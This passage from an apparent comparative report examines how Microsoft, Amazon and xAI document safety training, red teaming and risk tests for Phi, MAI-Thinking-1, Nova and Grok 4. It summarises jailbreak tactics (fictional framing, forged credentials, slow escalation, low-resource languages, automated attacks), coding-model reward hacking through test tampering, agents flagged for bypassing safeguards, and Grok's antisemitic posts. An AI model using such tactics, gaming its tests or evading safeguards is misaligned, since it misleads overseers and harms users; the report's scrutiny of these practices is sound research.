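As a side effect of the method, Phi-4-reasoning tends to repeat versions of the guidelines in its chain of thought. Microsoft said how this affects safety is an open research question. It also trained the model not to reveal the guidelines or its reasoning in the final answer. That training only helps in products that hide the reasoning, since anyone who runs the downloaded model can read everything it writes.

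One experiment shows that earlier safety training can survive this process. Microsoft applied the reasoning training to two versions of Phi-4, one from before its ordinary post-training and one from after. They reasoned about equally well, but the post-trained version did slightly better on safety tests. Abdin and colleagues credit Phi-4's earlier safety training, although that version had also received the rest of the post-training. They don't give the scores.

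Microsoft then gave Phi-4-reasoning-plus a short round of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems. The reward depended on correctness, length, format and repetition, but not on safety. Microsoft picked the final version by its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, whereas it had picked the final version of Phi-3 partly by safety tests. Training a model on something unrelated to safety can make it stop refusing some requests, so safety tests before and after this step would be especially useful.

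Microsoft continued the Phi line with a 15-billion-weight model for images and reasoning, the subject of its *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026).

### From MAI-1-preview to MAI-Thinking-1

The larger models come from Microsoft AI, a separate division. It announced MAI-1-preview in a blog post on 28 August 2025 and put it on LMArena, a site where the public compares models, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Launches Public Testing of First In-House Foundation Model*. Microsoft does not appear to have published a model card or technical report for the model. Votes on LMArena show which answers people like, but they give very little information about how Microsoft trained the model to refuse requests.

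Microsoft AI disclosed much more about its next general language model, MAI-Thinking-1. The model entered private preview on 2 June 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft’s first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch*. It has about 1 trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is more than 100 pages long and has separate sections on safety data, rewards and red teaming.

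Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* is shorter and much less useful than the technical report, to which it refers readers for safety. Under "Acceptable use policy", the card says only "The provider has not supplied this information", where the provider is Microsoft. Anyone who read only the card would badly underestimate how much the company had disclosed.

Microsoft AI has also released more specialised language models. One is MAI-Code-1-Flash, a smaller coding model derived from MAI-Thinking-1's training line, according to *MAI (Microsoft)* (2026), an unofficial wiki page on systems-analysis.ru. If so, it may have inherited some safety training, but further training on code could have changed its refusals.

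MAI-Cyber-1-Flash followed in July 2026. Microsoft restricts it to one of its own security systems because its abilities could also help attackers. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* says in its passage on responsible AI that the model was "trained and evaluated on responsible AI and safety". This general statement doesn't specify which requests the model learned to refuse, which a reader would want to know given the obvious potential for misuse.

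### How Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 to refuse

Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning: one for mathematics and science, one for coding and using software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them.

The safety data contains harmful prompts and borderline prompts. The model should refuse harmful prompts fully, or refuse the unsafe part and offer a safe alternative. It should help with borderline prompts, which touch on a sensitive subject but have an acceptable answer. The harmful prompts came from vendors, internal red teams and automated attacks, including some made with PyRIT, the toolkit Microsoft had used on Phi-3. Many of the borderline prompts came from ordinary training data that Microsoft AI had checked against its policies.

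AI judges scored each answer on whether it followed policy, whether it refused or helped as it should have, and whether its tone was right. A separate reward model, trained only on human preferences, scored each answer's general quality. Microsoft AI found that it couldn't just average these scores, because the reward model rated many of the wrong answers well. In an audit, 87.8% of the answers that broke policy received 3 or more from the reward model, on what appears to be a scale of 1 to 5.

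Its solution was a gate:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\min} & \text{if } y \text{ breaks policy} \\ \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, each $r_i$ is one of the scores, $w_i$ is its weight, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward.

Suppose policy compliance has a weight of 0.3 and quality a weight of 0.7, and all scores run from 0 to 1. A polished scam message scores 0 for compliance and 0.9 for quality, while a curt refusal scores 1 for compliance and 0.4 for quality. The weighted average is 0.63 for the scam and 0.58 for the refusal, so training would favour the scam. With the gate, the scam gets 0 and the refusal keeps its 0.58. If the judge misses the violation, however, the scam still gets a high reward.

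Training included a separate reward for honesty. The reward was highest for a confident correct answer, neutral for declining to answer, and lowest for a confident wrong answer. A correct but hesitant answer earned less than a confident correct one, so that the model wouldn't learn to hedge everything.

To combine the specialists, Microsoft AI trained one model on examples written by all three. Helpfulness and safety together made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because mathematical reasoning examples are much longer. Microsoft AI doesn't say how much of the 33% was safety data. A final, lighter round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals.

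Microsoft AI also tried to keep the coding specialist from cheating by finding published solutions online or in a project's history, or by tampering with the tests that graded it. It mostly did this by removing opportunities to cheat, for example by restricting internet access and deleting later changes from the project's history. This stops training from rewarding the cheating, but does not show that the model would behave well if it could cheat.

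Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models, meaning it did not use their output as training examples. Microsoft had used such output for Phi, with GPT-4 rewriting responses for Phi-3 and o3-mini writing the safety answers for Phi-4-reasoning. MAI-Thinking-1's refusals should therefore reflect Microsoft's own policies more directly, although Microsoft AI names only broad categories of those policies.

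### What the red teams and tests found

Internal red teamers ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios in 25 policy categories, each over 5 to 10 turns. The same few tactics kept working on different versions of the model: fictional framing, invented credentials, forged official documents, and conversations that began harmlessly and slowly escalated. Microsoft AI used these findings to create new training data.

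In the categories Microsoft AI prioritized, the overall success rate of attacks fell by about 22% between the version before these fixes and the final candidate. Jailbreak success fell by about 44%, hate and fairness problems by 43%, child safety problems by 30% and mental health attacks by 20%. Three of these four figures are well above 22%, so either mental health attacks weighed heavily in the total or the categories Microsoft AI didn't list improved less. Microsoft AI reports only relative reductions, as Microsoft did with the 75% reduction for Phi-3, and the two sets of results can't be compared because the prompts and starting points differed.

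Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors also found that requests the model refused in English could succeed in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay. Microsoft AI added attacks in these languages to the training data and says this closed "a significant portion" of the gap, but gives no figure.

For the finished model, it reports the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded, using about 9,500 prompts:

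| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One simple change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt or use several turns | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

The other companies' results include their safety filters. If MAI-Thinking-1 ran without any, as this caveat suggests, it did about as well on its own as its rivals did with filters. But its training data included several of the attack methods in the test, such as Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one model keeps refining the prompts that come closest to working. Microsoft AI had added more of this data after the red teams found that the model was vulnerable to this kind of attack. The result is therefore good evidence of how the model handles familiar attacks, but weaker evidence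 of how it handles new ones.

The internal red team worked mainly in English. It also didn't test the model's use of tools, which is a serious omission for a model that Microsoft sells partly for its ability to edit files and run code on its own.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework promises

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. It covers highly capable models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could act with a high degree of autonomy. Microsoft promises to publish information on these models' capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and the risk level it assigned, except details that would endanger security or reveal commercial secrets.

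Microsoft could keep this promise without describing its safety training, so the gates, judges and data sources described in the MAI-Thinking-1 report go beyond what it promised. The report gives less detail on the subjects that the framework does cover. Microsoft AI put structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release", and the report's safety chapters give no risk level. It tested whether the model refuses requests about such weapons, but that doesn't show what the model could do if someone got past the refusals. Microsoft may have decided that the model wasn't capable enough to need the full assessment, since it writes that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field".

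### Did detail fall as the models grew?

The amount of safety detail Microsoft published did not fall steadily as its models grew. MAI-Thinking-1 has roughly 70 times as many weights as Phi-4, yet Microsoft explains its safety rewards far more fully than anything in the Phi-4 report. Microsoft published counts that include safety examples for Phi-4 but not for Phi-4-reasoning, which is the same size. MAI-1-preview fits the idea that larger models get less documentation, but it was an early test release. There are too few models here, from at least two teams, to establish any general effect of size.

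Outsiders lost some ability to check the work. Anyone could download Phi-3 and repeat its XSTest run. But Microsoft AI offered MAI-Thinking-1 only through a private preview and measured its unnecessary refusals with an internal benchmark. It also ran some publicly available safety tests, including AIR-Bench, on which MAI-Thinking-1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 88. It didn't publish results with and without safety training, as Microsoft had for Phi-3.5-Vision.

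### Whether Phi counts as frontier evidence

Phi models are small and their weights are public, but Microsoft's best-known AI products have run on other models. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* notes that the company's AI efforts "leaned heavily" on OpenAI before it had models of its own. A sceptic could fairly object that Microsoft risked little by describing how it trained Phi, and that methods for a model that fits on a phone may not suit one with a trillion weights.

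Still, the Phi papers show what people at Microsoft knew how to do by 2024, and MAI-Thinking-1 is a partial check on whether that knowledge carried over to larger models. Both accounts include PyRIT, the AI Red Team and the practice of turning successful attacks into training data. But Phi-3 and Phi-4 relied on DPO, while Microsoft AI built MAI-Thinking-1's safety training around reinforcement learning and the policy gate. The Phi papers would therefore have been a poor guide to how Microsoft corrects faults in a larger model, though a fair guide to how it finds them.

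Neither set of documents has much information about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that many office workers use. Microsoft has said that Copilot will continue to run on OpenAI's models, according to IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI Models Explained*. OpenAI's system cards are therefore the better source on the safety training behind Copilot's answers. Any prompts and filters that Microsoft adds are separate from that training.

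## How Amazon describes safety training for Nova

Amazon announced the first five models in its Nova family in December 2024. Nova Micro handles only text, Nova Lite and Nova Pro also accept images and video, and the other two generate images and video. Businesses mainly use them through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon keeps Nova's weights private and puts filters around the models, so an outsider who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether it came from training or a filter.

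*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025), a combined technical report and model card, explains how Amazon built the Nova models. It describes safety in much less detail than Microsoft does for Phi-3, but it names the methods Amazon used in post-training, which Anthropic and OpenAI mostly leave out of their recent system cards. The report's chapter on responsible AI contains no safety scores.

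### From eight dimensions to training targets

Amazon organises its work on responsible AI around eight "dimensions": fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. It defines safety as "preventing harmful system output and misuse" and controllability as having ways to monitor and steer the system.

These definitions are too broad to train a model on directly, so Amazon turned the dimensions into "detailed design objectives". It based the objectives on laws, voluntary frameworks and its commitments to customers, and reviewed them internally. It then used them to guide decisions from data collection to the filters on the finished product.

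Amazon did not publish the detailed objectives, which largely determine what Nova refuses. If a bank's fraud team asked Nova for a realistic scam text message to use in staff training, a rule against "harmful system output and misuse" could justify either writing the message or declining. The objectives presumably settle cases like this.

Amazon applied safety training to the five dimensions that it says govern the model's behaviour: safety, fairness, veracity and robustness, controllability, and privacy and security. Another dimension, governance, concerns how Amazon's staff design and review a product, so it can't be taught to a model through training.

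### How Amazon trained the behaviour

Nova's post-training began with SFT on instructions paired with good answers. Amazon then trained a reward model on human preferences and used "methods like" DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Microsoft also lists for Phi-3.5. Amazon worked safety into these stages in four ways:

1. It wrote demonstrations of responsible behaviour, both single exchanges and longer conversations, in several languages.
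2. It ran "helpfulness/harmfulness studies" to decide how much of each kind of data to use in SFT.
3. It collected human preference data for RLHF and added a reward model specifically for responsible AI.
4. When tests or red teaming exposed a weakness, it collected similar examples for later rounds of SFT and RLHF.

The studies in the second step address the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues traced to too much safety data. Amazon probably trained versions of Nova on different data mixtures and compared them, but it doesn't publish the results or the mixture it chose.

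The separate reward model can give a low score to a polished but harmful answer that the general reward model rates highly. How well this works depends on how the developer combines the two scores. Simple averaging failed for MAI-Thinking-1, so Microsoft AI added its gate. Amazon doesn't explain how it combined the scores, or whether it used the separate reward model in PPO, to choose preference pairs for DPO, or both.

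The fourth step resembles Microsoft's break-fix cycle. If a tester got a phishing email out of Nova by posing as a security trainer, Amazon could collect requests with the same purpose but different pretexts, such as a film script or a school project. Training on these requests should teach Nova to refuse more than the original prompt. Amazon doesn't report how many rounds it ran or how much they improved the model.

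Several other statements in the same chapter sound like descriptions of training but mostly express a goal:

| What Amazon writes about | Method or aim? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of responsible behaviour | Method | Number, authors and examples |
| Choice of the SFT mixture | Method | Results and final shares |
| Preference data and a separate reward model | Method | Rating rules and how the scores were combined |
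| Removing some personal data from training "when feasible" | Method, in part | Which data and how much |
| Building "resiliency" against categories of attack | Aim | Any technique for doing so |
| Using explainability research to correct the model's behaviour | Aim | Techniques used and faults corrected |

### The filters around the model

Amazon distinguishes training from filtering more clearly than many developers do. It built separate moderation models, which it calls "a first and last line of defense". One checks the user's prompt for malicious or illegal material and attempts to get around Nova's training. Another checks Nova's answer against the design objectives. Amazon says these models let it respond faster to new threats and gaps in the training, which makes sense because updating a filter is much quicker than retraining Nova.

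According to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the service filters each prompt, adds information such as retrieved documents if the customer wants it, generates an answer, and filters that answer before returning it. The report answers an OECD questionnaire for companies that follow the G7's voluntary code on AI. Amazon names training data and filters as the two main ways to control Nova's behaviour, and counts SFT and RLHF as part of the training data.

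Otherwise the OECD report adds little on training, and many of its answers refer the reader to Amazon's other documents. But in this passage Amazon writes that "the model filters the prompt" and later "filters the completion", while its technical report describes the filters as separate models. When Amazon writes for customers and officials, "the model" can evidently mean the whole service, which makes Amazon's safety scores harder to interpret.

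According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), customers with an approved business reason can adjust the settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security in Nova Lite and Nova Pro. For example, a customer who moderates violent posts might need Nova to describe material it would normally block. Controls that protect children and privacy stay on.

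AWS doesn't explain whether the settings loosen the filters, alter hidden instructions, or give Nova a signal that Amazon trained it to follow. In any of these cases, two customers who send the same prompt to the same weights could get different answers, so a refusal from one customer's Nova isn't good evidence of how the model behaves for everyone.

### Red teaming on a large scale, with few results

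Amazon's internal red team developed more than 300 attack techniques and tried them alone and in combination. Amazon says the attacks covered several kinds of input and several languages, which it doesn't name. In one type of attack, testers hid harmful content inside an innocent-looking picture. The team judged each variation partly by how well it worked and how new it was to the version of the model being tested.

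Amazon also hired outside testers:

| Tester | Subject | Extent of the work |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence, a content moderation company | Harmful content and security attacks | More than 9,700 prompts in 20 categories |
| Deloitte | Biological weapons | 30 questions, with follow-up on worrying answers |
| Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University | Dangerous chemicals | 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals |
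| Nemesys Insights, a risk assessment firm | Radiological and nuclear threats | Eight experts, two scenarios, six hours of planning |

To repeat such attacks with little effort, Amazon adapted FLIRT, an automated method that some of its researchers had developed. It starts with prompts that people have marked as likely to produce a bad answer. A second language model reads some of these prompts and writes similar ones. Amazon sends the new prompts to Nova, keeps those that produce a prohibited answer, and uses them as examples for the next round. Amazon also used this system to look for false refusals, where Nova declines a harmless request.

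The chapter contains almost no results from Nova's safety tests. Amazon names three public benchmarks (BOLD, RealToxicityPrompts and MM-SafetyBench) without giving Nova's scores on any of them. It says Nova rated the hazards of common chemicals with "consistent accuracy" in single questions and in conversations, but gives no figure. It reports that 9,700 prompts came from ActiveFence, but not how many succeeded.

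Amazon's staff kept adding prompts to its internal benchmarks based on what the red teams found, so that Nova couldn't do well just by fitting a fixed set. This design is sensible, but it makes scores hard to compare over time, even inside the company.

### What changed in the later reports

On 30 April 2025, Amazon published a report on Nova Premier, then its most capable model, as an addendum to the first report (Amazon, 2025). The report on the Nova 2 family followed in December. In both, Amazon describes its approach as "similar" to that of earlier launches and keeps the same eight dimensions. Neither responsible-AI section describes the demonstrations, the preference data or the extra reward model.

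| | First Nova report | Nova Premier | Nova 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | SFT, RLHF and a separate reward model | Objectives applied during "post-training", with no method | Reference to earlier launches |
| Filters | Separate input and output models | "Runtime mitigations" | "Guardrails" |
| Main additions to testing | Not applicable | StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and tests for catastrophic risks | Tests with and without reasoning, and of the model as an agent |
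| New outside testers | The four listed above | Innodata | Chatterbox Labs, Gray Swan and others |
| Scores for refusing harmful requests | None | None | None |

The Nova 2 report refers back to an earlier report, which is reasonable if the method stayed the same. But Amazon also says it kept updating how it put the objectives into practice, without specifying what it changed, so readers can't tell whether the 2024 reward model was still in use.

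The omission matters more for Nova 2, because three of its four models can reason at length before they answer. Microsoft explained how it produced safe reasoning examples for Phi-4-reasoning, but Amazon reports only that it tested Nova 2 with reasoning on and off. Amazon also worked with partners on D-REX, a benchmark for detecting deceptive reasoning, but gives no score for Nova. AWS hides the reasoning, so customers can't check it themselves.

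Amazon wrote that its tests of Nova Premier ensured "consistent rejection of unsafe or ambiguous prompts", but the Nova 2 report drops the word "ambiguous". Taken literally, the earlier wording means that Amazon wanted Premier to decline borderline requests, whereas Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 to help with them. Amazon may have changed its policy between the two models, or it may only have edited the sentence.

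In the safety chapter of the Nova 2 report, Amazon includes one table of numbers, showing how well Nova labels other people's text as safe or unsafe. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are lowered by both missed violations and false alarms. Nova 2 Lite scored 85.84 on the Aegis benchmark, the best result in the table, and 84.73 on WildGuard. Amazon describes "significant jumps" over the first Nova models. This is true of most results, but Nova 2 Pro scored 81.39 on Aegis, below Nova Pro's 84.37.

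Amazon says that this test is "not directly related to model safety", but also calls the results a sign of "corresponding alignment". The first description is the better one, because a model can recognise a threatening letter and still write one. The same limitation applies to DecodingTrust in the Phi-3 paper.

### Safety scores on the service card

More useful figures appear in a document that readers of the technical reports could easily miss. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* is a service card, a guide for customers that AWS published for the version of December 2025. It gives three results, all on private sets of prompts:

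| Prompts | Number | Safe responses | Unsafe responses (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meant to elicit harm, such as self-harm or cruelty to animals | 6,400 | Over 98% | Fewer than 128 |
| Toxic content, such as gore, insults and hate symbols | 8,500 | Over 95% | Fewer than 425 |
| Meant to elicit biased answers | 1,400 | 95.8% | About 59 |

These scores are respectable if the prompts were difficult, but outsiders can't judge whether they were. A model that refused everything would score 100% on all three tests in the table. AWS also tested Nova 2 Lite on harmless prompts but didn't report how many it refused.

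AWS credits the toxic-content result to "end-to-end guardrails", so that result includes the effect of the filters. It attributes the other two results to Nova 2 Lite. However, the card covers the model as customers use it through Bedrock, and AWS again writes that "the model filters the prompt", so the filters probably contributed to all three scores. The scores don't show how often Nova 2 Lite would refuse on its own, or how much safety training improved its refusals.

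The card is clearer about language limits. Nova 2 Lite supports over 200 languages, but AWS intends its guardrails for only 15 of them and tells customers to check the output carefully in the rest. The warning is useful because Amazon's list of 15 also lacks Yoruba, Burmese and the other languages in which testers got round MAI-Thinking-1's refusals.

AWS also gives three examples of requests that the service declines: how to make a bomb, how to produce meth and how to harm animals. These are easy cases, and customers would learn more about the refusal policy from a harder one, such as a chemistry teacher's question about explosive reactions.

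In 2026, an outside assessment, AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite*, gave two C+ grades to the training data summary that AWS publishes through the card under EU rules. Such summaries cover where the data came from and aren't meant to explain how a developer taught a model to refuse.

### How Amazon tested Nova Premier for catastrophic risks

Amazon's most detailed safety document, the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, covers a narrower subject, severe risks from highly capable models, and complements the eight dimensions. Amazon presented it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It sets a "critical capability threshold" in each of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. Amazon promises not to release a model that crosses a threshold unless it has suitable safeguards.

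A model crosses Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its expert-level instruction goes well beyond what public sources offer and would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. It crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose a severe risk.

Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, describe how Amazon's responsible-AI team applied the framework. On public benchmarks of relevant knowledge, Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro:

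| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP-Chem | The same for chemistry | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA | Choosing the fix for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding and correcting such faults without options to choose from | 10% | 23% |

A higher score here means more capability, which for these purposes is a bad sign.

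Nemesys Insights then selected 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts graded each answer blind, though the paper doesn't specify what was hidden from them. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that about 72 of the 120 prompts had that mark.

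The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold. Amazon treated the trial as exploratory and promised stricter trials for later models.

Amazon tested its models on cyber operations with questions about security and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on the questions but solved no more challenges. For instance, it unpacked a compressed program and found the string, but in harder challenges it often described the right attack without completing it. Amazon's security staff also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that evades detection and find unknown flaws in software. They judged it below the threshold.

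In the AI research evaluation, Nova Premier attempted open-ended engineering tasks from RE-Bench, such as repairing a damaged model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed six of these tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. METR agreed that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold, and thought that better prompts or modest fine-tuning probably wouldn't change that.

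Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was "safe for public release", and later that year it concluded the same about Nova 2. In the Nova 2 report, Amazon names the benchmarks and says the models stayed below all three thresholds, but it gives no scores and describes the CBRN assessment as ongoing.

### Why the verdict says little about safety training

A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone with dangerous intentions, while safety training is supposed to affect which requests the model refuses. A model could write a convincing scam text message aimed at an elderly man for everyone who asked and still pass all three parts of Amazon's framework, which cover only weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and automated research. A model that could provide very dangerous information might refuse every request for it, but it would especially need a careful capability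 evaluation because a jailbreak could undo the refusals.

In the Nemesys trial, Nova Premier did badly on refusals, answering most of the prompts that experts thought it should definitely decline. It still passed the threshold test, because its answers weren't complete enough to let a beginner make a weapon. Amazon didn't explain why the model answered so many of these prompts despite its training, or say whether it retrained the model afterwards.

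Amazon's simulations with several AI agents gave similar results. Across 100 rounds, other models judged whether the agents used tools unsafely, bypassed safeguards or ignored limits. They flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a more capable model engages in more complex behaviour, so there is more to flag. That may be part of the explanation, but a near doubling deserves attention in any account of safety training. Amazon considers it acceptable because no behaviour crossed a critical threshold.

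Content filters that were active during testing also complicate the verdict. In its answers to the OECD, Amazon says it applies the thresholds using "maximal capability assessments", meaning tests of the most a model can do. Yet in one capture-the-flag challenge, content filters blocked Nova Premier before it could produce the final attack. METR noticed that filters were also active in the research scenarios it reviewed, and recommended repeating some tests without them.

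Amazon interprets several of the unfinished attacks as likely signs of "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If so, Nova Premier may be more capable than its score indicates, and Amazon should have measured that capability with the safeguards off. If the model was instead unable to finish the attacks, the failures are no evidence of good safety training. The published traces don't show which explanation is right. The conclusion on AI research is better supported, because METR looked for abilities hidden behind refusals in the RE-Bench transcripts and found no sign of them.

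### What Nova Forge and Ergo let others examine

Amazon launched Nova Forge, a service for building custom versions of its models, together with Nova 2. Paying Nova Forge customers get access to intermediate checkpoints from Nova's training, which the public does not. They also received early access to Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, which were still in preview in mid-2026, according to *Nova (Amazon)*, an unofficial wiki page on systems-analysis.ru.

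Amazon's reports don't compare Nova before and after safety training. A customer with access to a checkpoint from before that training could make the comparison by sending the same 1,000 requests for scam messages to the checkpoint and to the finished model, with the filters either off or set the same way for both. If the checkpoint wrote 700 of the messages and the finished model wrote 30, post-training would have made a large difference.

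The customer would still have to interpret the result carefully. Amazon mixed safety into its general post-training, so the comparison would also reflect everything else Nova learned in between. A very early checkpoint might fail to write a scam message because it can't yet follow instructions well, and someone could mistake that for caution. The customer also couldn't learn the design objectives or the rules that Amazon's raters followed from the weights.

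Customers who train Nova further can accidentally weaken its refusals. AWS says it uses "a robust adaptation method" to limit such damage when customers fine-tune its models. It doesn't describe the method, and it makes customers responsible for testing the fine-tuned models.

In December 2026 Amazon introduced Ergo, a model for coding and for agents that carry out business tasks, and published its weights on Hugging Face, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Ergo is not part of the Nova family, so testing it can't fill the gaps in the Nova reports. But people who download it can run it without Amazon's moderation models and measure how often it refuses. Amazon also announced Greenlight at the event, a tool that enforces rules on AI agents from outside the system they run in. Greenlight may stop an agent from issuing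 a refund it shouldn't, but it isn't included with the downloaded weights.

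## xAI and Grok 4: a late model card and safety by system prompt

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Grok is its chatbot, which people use in a separate app and on Musk's social network X. Amazon named its training methods for Nova but published few safety scores. For Grok 4, xAI published more scores but only a paragraph about training, and it said openly that much of the model's good behaviour depended on the system prompt. It did so six weeks after the model went on sale.

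### What xAI had published before Grok 4

xAI and other developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), the developers promised, among other things, to disclose what their models can do and to be open about how they assess the risks.

On 10 February 2025, xAI published a draft Risk Management Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. The draft contained example thresholds for test results, and xAI promised an updated version within three months. The update took six months, and xAI never put the draft into effect, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices.

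xAI released Grok 3 in early 2025 without a model card. Nolan reports that xAI had not publicly disclosed safety testing for Grok 4 or the versions before it. Outsiders could read some of Grok's system prompts, which xAI published on the code-sharing site GitHub, but these contain nothing about how xAI trained the model.

### A launch in a bad week

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt. Czopek (2025) reported that it instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Late the next day, Musk and his researchers launched Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream without mentioning the posts, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*.

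The posts came from Grok 3, so they are only indirect evidence about Grok 4. But Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4* on 10 July that the new model had no model card. xAI had not disclosed its training methods or datasets either, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

Willison first guessed that the new lines in the public prompt had caused the posts. xAI then ran "multiple ablations", removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and blamed three other lines, which it had left out of the prompts it published. According to the post-mortem that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI told Grok in one of these lines that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and in another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

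Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt fully explained Grok's behavior. Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been less careful about the safety of the model itself. He offered no test of other models, but his reasoning is sound up to a point, because if a few lines about tone are enough to make a model praise Hitler, its training did not make it very resistant.

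Grok 4 soon had two faults of its own. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and sometimes gave that as the answer. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Willison (2025) reported on 15 July that xAI had corrected both faults by changing the system prompt and had published the changes.

The blog post *Grok 4 Various Things* acknowledges that such a patch is the fastest fix and sometimes the best one, but objects that it leaves the underlying model unchanged. This matters particularly for the second fault, because the tendency to consult Musk's opinions may still have been in the weights after xAI instructed Grok 4 to base its answers on independent analysis.

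### The dispute over testing

In mid-July, safety researchers at two competitors publicly criticised xAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that Barak said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without any documentation of safety testing.

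The critics' employers compete with xAI, and other developers had also fallen short on safety reporting. OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro came months late, according to All Global News' *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their releases, but said they at least did something to assess safety beforehand and documented their findings. The comparison still favours the critics, because xAI had not published a card for any model.

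Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Al-Sibai reports that he called it "false" that xAI had done no "dangerous capability evals". Nolan and *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, published by Transformer, describe his reply the same way, and both note that the results were missing.

Hendrycks's reply didn't answer Barak's doubt about safety training. A capability test, like those Amazon ran on Nova Premier, doesn't show whether a company trained its model to refuse anything.

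### When the card appeared

The available version of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is labelled "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the launch. The card most likely first appeared that day. "Last updated" might suggest an earlier version, but there is no sign of one. AI Lab Watch describes the card as xAI's first for any model and reports that it came out together with the final Risk Management Framework.

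xAI changed the card a day or two later without changing the date or announcing the edit. The first version had a paragraph on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had found that Grok 4 without its safeguards might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, and that other companies' leading models posed a similar risk. xAI deleted that paragraph and the institute's name, but kept a statement that "third-party testing" had found Grok 4 less capable than a human professional at carrying out cyberattacks. Readers of the current version can't tell who did the testing.

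The card includes results from tests for dangerous capabilities, which fits Hendrycks's account. But xAI gives no dates for the tests, so the results don't prove that it ran them before launch.

### One paragraph on training

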